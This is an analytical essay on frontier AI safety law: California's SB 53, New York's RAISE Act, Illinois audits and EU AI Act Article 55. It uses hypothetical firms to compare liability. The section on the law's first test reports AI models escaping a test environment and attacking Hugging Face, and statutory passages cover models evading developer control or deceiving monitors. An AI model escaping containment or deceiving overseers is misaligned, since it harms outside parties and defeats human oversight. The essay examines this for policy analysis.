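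Suppose two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each build a model that may be able to attack computer networks by itself. Alder's framework requires outside security experts to spend four weeks before every release trying to make the model break into a copy of a hospital's network. Birch's framework requires its own staff to ask the model a set of written questions about hacking and to "take the answers into account".

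| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Four weeks of attacks by outside experts | A written test, whose results managers consider |
| Conduct | Stops after two weeks, finding nothing, and releases the model | Runs the test, sees a worrying score, discusses it and releases the model |
| Result | No harm | The model attacks hospitals on its own and 60 patients die |
| Penalty under SB 53 for the release | Up to $1 million | None |

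Alder is liable under SB 53 and Birch is not, although Alder tested its model far more thoroughly. Birch's decision to release its model complied with the Act. Birch would still have to report the attack to the state and could be penalised if it didn't, and the victims' families might sue it for negligence. A duty of reasonable care would probably have reversed the result, since Alder's two weeks of expert testing may have been enough and Birch ignored a warning.

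The law therefore gives companies a small financial reason to promise less. If Alder's framework contains 40 precise promises and each has a 2 per cent chance of being broken in a year, Alder can expect 0.8 violations a year, with expected penalties of at most $800,000. With only five promises, the expected penalties would be at most $100,000. The $700,000 saving is 0.14 per cent of the smallest revenue at which the duty applies, so a company is unlikely to weaken its plan to get it. The penalty is also too small to do much to stop a company from breaking its plan when following it would mean a delay that costs tens of millions of dollars.

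Bad publicity may matter more than the penalty. Because both frameworks are public, a journalist, a hospital or an insurer can compare them and ask Birch why its testing is so thin. This puts pressure on Birch only if its customers care more about the testing than about the model's price or quality.

### The closed definition of catastrophic risk

The ten topics concern only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines more narrowly than SB 1047 defined critical harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

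- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did the same, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

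SB 53 has no catch-all like the one in SB 1047, so it does not cover a terrorist plot to bomb several airliners with a model's help, however many people die. It also does not cover an attack on a power grid that a criminal gang directs step by step with a model as its expert adviser. SB 1047 would have covered the gang's attack if the model had given precise instructions for it. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or has escaped someone's control.

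The size requirements exclude other cases. A model that stole $600 million from pensioners on its own initiative would have met SB 1047's minimum of $500 million, but not SB 53's minimum of $1 billion. A model that stole $2 billion through thousands of unrelated frauds might also fall outside SB 53's definition, because the loss must come from a single incident.

A company may put more in its plan than the Act requires, but it has no duty to look for dangers outside the definition. In this respect, SB 53 works like a list of banned practices. If a developer finds a new kind of risk that matches none of the three routes, it can ignore that risk without violating the statute, even if the risk affects millions of people.

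### The ban on misleading statements

Section 22757.12(e) forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely assures the public that a model is safe without having looked at the test results could still break the law, because the assurance may not be reasonable.

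This clause applies a general standard, reasonableness, to what a company says about its precautions. Birch may run a weak test as long as it doesn't call the test rigorous. If it says nothing about the test's quality, it has little risk of violating the clause.

The Act also requires companies to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must report incidents, avoid misleading statements and publish a shorter transparency report, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

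### The case for letting developers write the standard

Supporters of this design point out that little is known about which precautions work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, describes an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design the precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, which later laws can build on. John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute. He thinks AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so he would start with mandatory transparency, which he also values for holding developers to their safety commitments.

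According to finding 1(l) of SB 53, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. A company could quietly abandon a voluntary promise whenever a competitor got ahead, but SB 53 requires it to either keep the promise or announce and justify any change.

The design also addresses the main complaint in the debate on SB 1047, that developers could not know what reasonable care required. A company should understand a plan it wrote itself. In Kaplow's terms, the law's content is set before the conduct, as with a rule, and the state does not have to pay for the drafting. This advantage shrinks if companies write vague plans. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" would bring back the uncertainty of a duty of care, and the attorney general may not think a penalty of at most $1 million justifies a long trial over what "appropriate" means.

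The companies had their own reasons to like this approach, since they would naturally prefer to write the standard themselves. Anthropic supported the bill, and in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* it recommended public visibility into safety practices as a way of "preserving private sector agility". Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report and co-wrote the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. None of this makes the argument about missing evidence wrong.

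### The case against

Americans for Responsible Innovation regards SB 53 as a good first step that would be "woefully inadequate" as a national law. Its most serious criticism is that the Act would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovered from a model already in use. If a company promises in its framework to reduce such risks, it must keep that promise, but it decides whether to make the promise and how long to leave it in the framework.

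The group also objects that the Act has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The California report had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification, using the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort what the public knows. SB 53 enacts the "trust" half of the report's approach much more fully than the "verify" half. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write, and the Act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the underlying test results.

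That makes employees important, but late amendments also reduced their protection. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes the change. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and exclude contractors. An engineer at Birch who trains models but has no safety role must rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law. Birch's weak testing does not violate SB 53, so an engineer who reports it may have no protection under either law. Employees who qualify under SB 53 can also report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule.

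Some of the group's criticisms apply mainly to a federal version. For example, it worries that Congress could not update the definitions quickly, but California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Still, Newsom agreed with the group's overall judgment. It quotes him as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

### The law's first test

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of this triggered the Act's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed the attack voluntarily. State officials confirmed that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's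 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk was of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and the attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near that scale. The Act also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This provision was the state's best argument for requiring a report, but it was difficult to apply to models that had deliberately been put in a test environment.

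Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to Constantin, the proposal would make the law cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Adding this kind of harm matters more than covering earlier stages of development. The Act already deals with internal use, and its incident form includes a question about it, but its list of harms did not include the kind done to Hugging Face.

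OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules because of the escapes. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change to its framework and give reasons, but not to ensure that the change prevents another escape. Outsiders can therefore see whether a revision tightens or loosens the rules.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53, but does not cite SB 53.

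According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given its decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state still has to prove these allegations. They concern foreseeable danger and poor precautions, the usual subjects of a case about reasonable care, but SB 53 gives the attorney general no claim on those grounds unless OpenAI also broke its own framework.

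The complaint also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. If false, that assurance could also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the state would first have to connect it with catastrophic risk or with OpenAI's framework. Bonta avoids that argument by relying on unfair competition law, which also lets him ask for an injunction. SB 53 does not provide for an injunction against an unsafe release or test. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill that would strengthen the state's safeguards and set "speed limits" on AI development, as CBS News reports in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

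## The RAISE Act: the ban on unreasonable risk that New York passed and then repealed

New York's legislature passed a bill imposing a duty much like the one Newsom had vetoed in California, and then replaced it with a version of SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which passed both chambers in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. She signed the rewritten Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

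### The duty and the ban in the first version

The bill that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. Before releasing a model, a company had to publish a safety plan and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Section 1421(1)(e) also required it to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Section 1421(2) banned releasing any model if doing so would create such a risk.

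Clause (e) was a residual duty, because it named no particular safeguards. Suppose a company fully follows its safety plan, but the plan has no test for rarely used languages. A week before launch, the company learns that its model refuses to discuss nerve agents in English but explains them in Icelandic. Clause (e) would still have required the company to fix the problem if it created an unreasonable risk.

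The bill was stricter than SB 1047 in several ways. Both clauses depended on how much risk remained and did not mention reasonable care. In SB 1047, only the ban on release depended on the remaining risk. The attorney general could have sought penalties before anyone was hurt, whereas SB 1047 required harm or an imminent danger. The ban arguably continued after launch too, since "deploy" meant using a model or making it available. On that reading, a company that discovered a serious danger six months after launch could not have just kept the service running.

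The duty covered a much narrower range of harms. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It counted only if it came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The company was responsible for harm from another person's misuse of the model only if the company's own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

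### The objections and the deal

Critics disliked the bill's broad wording. According to the Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, the attorney general would have had "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the attorney general's power, because the attorney general would have chosen whom to sue, but a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. Still, a company facing a lawsuit just before a launch might have given in without waiting for the ruling.

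Hochul made a similar complaint in the memorandum she issued when she signed the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her as saying that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fairer criticism of the RAISE Act than it would have been of SB 1047, which gave courts four considerations for judging a developer's care. The legislature could have answered it by adding a similar list or by asking an agency to publish examples of appropriate safeguards, but the deal removed the duty instead.

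Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and treated it as her best offer, and that legislators refused to weaken the bill that much. They eventually won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new oversight office and a requirement that safety plans be detailed. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the rule that used computing costs to decide which companies the law covered.

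Both sponsors presented the result as a victory. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". That is a reasonable claim if the comparison is with California's law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill the bill or weaken it.

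New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it early the next year, through a "chapter amendment". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that Hochul's signature depended on such an agreement. The first version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about 19 March 2026, but Hochul signed the amendment postponing and replacing it eight days after that date. The ban on unreasonably risky models may therefore have formally been in force for about a week.

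### What New York lost, kept and added

The amendment, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals and replaces the whole article.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safeguards | Whatever is "appropriate" | Whatever the company promises in its framework |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
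| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Critical harm and several kinds of near miss | SB 53's narrower list |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments |
| Misleading statements | Banned if the company knows they are misleading, in or about required documents | Banned more widely, unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
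| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Regulations | None | The new office may adopt them |

Both versions have a savings clause. The new version also copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its finding about "due care". As in SB 53, no binding clause implements that finding.

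Route Fifty reported that developers would still have to warn about unsafe models in their safety plans. The enacted text has no separate clause on warnings, although the published summary of risk assessments may amount to a warning if the results are bad.

The change in coverage matters most for young companies. Under the first version, a start-up that had spent $300 million on computing but earned only $20 million would have had every duty in the Act. Under the second, it has only the lighter duties that SB 53 gives smaller developers, and the attorney general cannot seek the Act's penalties if it neglects those duties.

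The reporting deadline is the clearest improvement on California's law, which allows 15 days. Suppose a company learns on Monday that one of its models has escaped its control and attacked a hospital's computers, and that patients there have died. If the facts support a reasonable belief that the model caused the deaths, the company must report to New York by Thursday, even if it is still investigating.

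A faster reporting deadline does not help when an event falls outside the definition of an incident. The first version covered near misses, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version would probably have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The second version uses California's definition, under which state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report.

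New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each of the ten topics, while California's law requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. The difference in wording could matter, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the required frameworks as identical. Birch, the imaginary company that promised only to "take the answers into account" after a written test, might satisfy California's law with that phrase. New York's attorney general could argue that the phrase lacks detail and seek a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". Birch could then comply by describing its weak procedure more fully.

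The new Act contains one flat ban on releasing models, in section 1428, which forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the new office's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and does not have to describe the model's dangers. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share. Once a company has filed and paid, the RAISE Act allows it to release a model that it believes has a one-in-ten chance of causing mass deaths, as long as its framework allows the release and the company does not mislead anyone about the risk.

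Even without the RAISE Act's injunctions, the attorney general can seek court orders against repeated illegal acts in business under an older statute, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law. But the RAISE Act itself no longer makes it illegal to release a dangerous model, so the attorney general could use the older statute against such a release only if the company had also broken its framework, another part of the Act or some other law.

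### Could the new office restore the duty by regulation?

Section 1429 lets the new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article". California gave no agency comparable power over its law. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the authority broad, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some of New York's provisions as a "marked departure" from California's.

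An ambitious regulator could use the Act's definition of a framework, which, like California's, refers to protocols that "mitigate" catastrophic risks. It might adopt a rule that a document counts as a framework only if the company commits in it to reducing every serious risk the company finds to a stated level. The attorney general could then penalise a company for omitting that commitment or breaking it. In practice, this would restore much of the duty that the legislature repealed.

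A court would probably strike the rule down. The office may implement the Act's provisions, but none of them requires a company to make its models safe. Section 1429 also gives examples of what the office may add, and they concern reporting and publication, such as information after an incident. The words "including but not limited to" allow other kinds of information, but they don't obviously allow orders about safeguards. A judge could read the mention of reporting and publication as excluding a power to set safety standards, and here that negative inference would favour developers.

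The Act's history further weakens the argument for such a rule. In 1987, in *Boreali v. Axelrod*, New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly considered such restrictions and failed to agree on them. An AI developer challenging such a rule would have a better argument than the challengers in *Boreali* did, because the legislature enacted a duty to use appropriate safeguards and then repealed it.

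The office could more safely require companies to be precise. It might make each framework state how many days a model is tested, who tests it and what result would stop a release. It might also ask a company to explain why it doesn't take a precaution that most of its rivals take. Birch could still release the model, but it would have to publish that it tests for one day and employs no outside experts, which would embarrass it more than its present wording does.

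From January 2028, the office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it may recommend changes to the Act, including adding a real duty of care.

### Preparing for January 2027

The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer. Hochul announced his appointment as deputy director in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT will receive incident reports and can fine companies that do not register or pay, while the attorney general brings the larger cases.

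On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated team for those cases, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, previously a lawyer in James's economic justice division, will lead it. The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate deepfakes. Its specialists could bring cases under older laws too, as California's attorney general has done against OpenAI.

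The unit will need information that companies do not volunteer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version of the act lacks the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The gap is smaller than in California because New York's general whistleblower law protects workers, including many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In September, James urged AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, where they can report anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

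The state also plans to test models itself. Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, reported in November that a new centre would independently test frontier systems. Its researchers will examine whether people can manipulate the systems or use them to produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Such tests could show that a company's published account of its model is wrong, but the RAISE Act gives the state no power to stop the release of a dangerous model that the company has described accurately.

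Hochul now wants stronger rules than the ones she negotiated. In September she raised the possibility of a "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) called this "a significant about-face". *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reported that in November she signed a five-year moratorium on selling toys with AI chatbots and promised more AI regulation in her next annual address. The kill switch and the moratorium are both specific measures, and neither would bring back the general duty.

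Federal action could still interfere with the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Hochul signed the first version a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The order announced a task force to challenge such laws in court, and a draft bill in Congress would override some of them.

### Illinois and the limits of an outside audit

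California and New York mostly rely on companies to report on themselves. Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, adds annual outside audits starting in 2028. California may follow, since Newsom ordered officials in September to speed up a system for independent safety audits, according to StateScoop.

An auditor needs a standard to compare a company's conduct with. Accountants use standards that the company did not write, so the company cannot turn a loss into a profit by redefining profit. When an AI developer's own framework is the standard, the auditor can check whether the developer kept its promises but has no basis for deciding whether those promises were good enough.

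Alder, the company that promised four weeks of attacks by outside experts and stopped after two, would fail such an audit. The auditor could see from the experts' contracts and access records when the work ended. Without an audit, the broken promise might never be discovered. An auditor could just as easily check who approved a release, how the company protects its model weights and whether the published summary matches the internal test results.

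Birch would pass the audit, because the framework required only that staff run the written test and that managers meet to discuss the worrying score, and the auditor would find that they had done both. The auditor could also repeat the test, get the same score and confirm that Birch had recorded it correctly. If the auditor found a danger that Birch had never looked for, Birch would still not have breached the framework, but it would at least find it harder to keep assuring the public in good faith that the model was safe.

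If a company makes a vague promise in its framework, such as "appropriate safeguards", the auditor must either accept the company's view of what is appropriate or apply their own. If several auditors applied the same view, they could gradually create the standard that the legislature did not write. That is less likely if developers choose and pay their auditors, because they can avoid the strict ones.

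Audits also change a company's incentive to make promises. Suppose a company has made 40 precise promises, breaks an average of 0.8 of them a year, and would owe $1 million for each breach the state discovers. If the state discovers one breach in ten, the company's expected penalties are $80,000 a year. If audits raise that rate to six in ten, its expected penalties rise to $480,000. The company can reduce this cost by keeping more of its promises, or by making fewer of them when it next revises its framework.

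A general duty would give the auditor a standard that the company could not lower. Under the first RAISE Act, an auditor could have asked whether a model's safeguards were appropriate, and SB 1047's auditors would have had to consider whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Birch would probably have failed that kind of audit. Anthropic was uneasy about giving auditors such a job, which takes far more judgement than checking whether a test lasted four weeks.

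## Article 55 of the EU AI Act: the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable AI models to assess and mitigate large-scale risks, and it does not limit those risks to a few named kinds. Newsom vetoed a general duty of this kind in California, and New York's legislature repealed one. The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce it a year later.

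### Four obligations and a broad class of harms

Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission can also designate models below that figure. It explains in its answers to frequently asked questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine this classification.

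The text of the article, which activeMind.legal reproduces in *Article 55*, requires a provider to:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
2. "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
3. document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
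4. give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The second obligation is the general duty, and its scope depends on how Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

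The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it has no list of weapons. A terrorist plot to bomb several airliners with a model's help could qualify as a risk to public security, although SB 53 does not cover it. A model that stole $2 billion through thousands of unrelated frauds could also qualify, because the EU definition does not require the loss to come from a single incident. Large-scale discrimination could count as a harm to fundamental rights.

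The duty's main limit is that it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. People can already make sexual deepfakes with small models that anyone can download, so a provider could argue that its larger model adds no systemic risk of that kind. A single $50 million fraud would probably be too small to have a significant impact on the EU market.

Article 55 also does not cover less capable AI. A firm that sells a small program for predicting which customers will put up with a price rise has no duty under it. When preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

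### No required level of safety

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify by how much. Suppose a provider finds that its model has a 10 per cent chance of causing an epidemic and adds a filter that lowers the chance to 9 per cent. On a literal reading, it has assessed and mitigated the risk. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act avoided this problem by referring to "unreasonable" risk. EU judges interpret laws in light of their purpose, so they would probably reject the literal reading, but they would still have to decide how large a reduction is enough.

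*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary code written by independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers with duties under Article 55. Companies that sign it commit to ensuring that the systemic risks from their models are "acceptable". Like SB 1047's ban on release, this commitment depends on how much risk remains, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

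### From a possible risk to a decision on release

The Code sets out a process that each signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market:

1. **Identify.** The company lists the risks that the model could pose, decides which of them are systemic and writes scenarios for how each could come about.
2. **Analyse.** It gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a grade such as "moderate".
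3. **Judge.** It compares the results with its own acceptance criteria, and adds a safety margin in case the tests have missed something or the safeguards fail.
4. **Mitigate.** If a risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards, such as vetting users or filtering what the model produces, and goes back to the first step.
5. **Decide.** It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary.

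The company must repeat the process if its reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold, for example after a near miss or a jump in the model's abilities. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance.

If Birch, the imaginary company that only asked its model written questions about hacking, signed the Code, that test would not be enough. Every signatory must assess the risk of cyberattacks with state-of-the-art testing. Testers must search for unexpected behaviour and draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a real attacker could. Birch would also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model was no riskier than one that had already passed or Birch searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 working days.

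Suppose that Birch's criteria place a model in a higher risk tier once it can break into a test network in 10 per cent of attempts, and that this tier requires vetted users and constant monitoring. The evaluators record a success rate of 6 per cent. As a safety margin, Birch assumes that a determined attacker could double that rate, so it must treat the rate as 12 per cent and put the stricter safeguards in place before release. It must then test whether attackers can get round these safeguards, and reassess the risk.

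If Birch's criteria had started the higher tier at 30 per cent, the same model with the same test results would have gone on sale with ordinary safeguards.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The Code does not specify whether 10 or 30 per cent is right. It is much more precise about theft, requiring signatories to protect their models against, among others, a group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It gives no such figures for the acceptable probability of a mass-casualty attack or for how capable a model must be before stricter safeguards apply.

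*AI Red Lines* pointed out this weakness. Birch has an obvious reason to choose 30 per cent, since the higher figure spares it the expense of vetting and monitoring users.

The Code does limit that choice. For the risks it names, a company must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. The company must also justify in writing how its criteria keep the risk acceptable. Its safety framework must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers, so on paper a company cannot comply just by matching its rivals.

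The AI Office also receives each company's unredacted framework and a report justifying every release. It doesn't have to accept them, because under the Code's own terms, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A company that follows a lax framework is therefore safe under SB 53 but not under Article 55. However, the company's own standard applies until the Commission shows that the company's criteria were inappropriate, and it would have to do so in a dispute with the people who know the model best.

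Outsiders can put less pressure on companies in the EU than in California. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive details. A journalist who wanted to compare Birch's 30 per cent with a rival's 10 per cent might not find either figure.

### Four named risks and a search for others

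The Code combines a short list with a general duty. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must then look for other systemic risks of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include damage to public mental health, threats to economic security, concentration of power and harm to "non-human welfare". The company must also consider past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office.

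The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing "a non-exhaustive set" that is only the minimum. A lawyer therefore cannot easily argue that a danger falls outside the duty because a list in the Code omits it.

Suppose a provider learns that its new model is so good at keeping people company that hundreds of thousands of teenagers have stopped seeing their friends. This doesn't clearly fit any of the four named risks, since the model may not be manipulating anyone. The provider must still consider whether the effect on public mental health is a systemic risk. If it is, the provider needs acceptance criteria for that risk and may have to change the model.

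The duty is looser for risks that are not on the list. The company decides whether any exist, and it may use criteria other than measurable tiers where tiers do not suit the risk. A company could spend weeks testing whether its model can help to make a pathogen and cover the other risks in two pages. It must describe its search for risks in its report to the AI Office, so a superficial search would show in the report, but someone would still have to read it and object.

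People may also remember only the list. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) described the AI Office's job as holding developers to account "across four categories of catastrophic risk". The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), adds threats to fundamental rights to those four and presents all five as examples. One news article is slight evidence and does not show how engineers or managers read the Code, but it does show how easily a reader can reduce an open duty to its best-known examples.

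### Who has signed, and what the others must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which concern duties under a different article. Meta has not signed any of it.

A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has the duty and must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not list any such means. Meta could submit its own safety framework and test results, and argue that they control systemic risk as well as the Code's process would. It would avoid the Code's fixed procedures, but would have more to explain and know less in advance about what the Commission will accept.

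Signing a code of practice has legal advantages, though it does not give a company a safe harbour. The Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A harmonised European standard, which is a technical standard that EU bodies adopt for use with a particular law, offers stronger protection. A provider that complies with one is presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers.

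### The Commission's powers over models

The AI Office has "sole authority" to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so providers do not face 27 national regulators on these duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require measures that reduce risk and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, left the Office's powers unchanged.

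Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. It can do so even if nobody has been harmed and the provider has followed its own framework. This power goes further than the injunctions in SB 1047 because the Commission does not need a court order.

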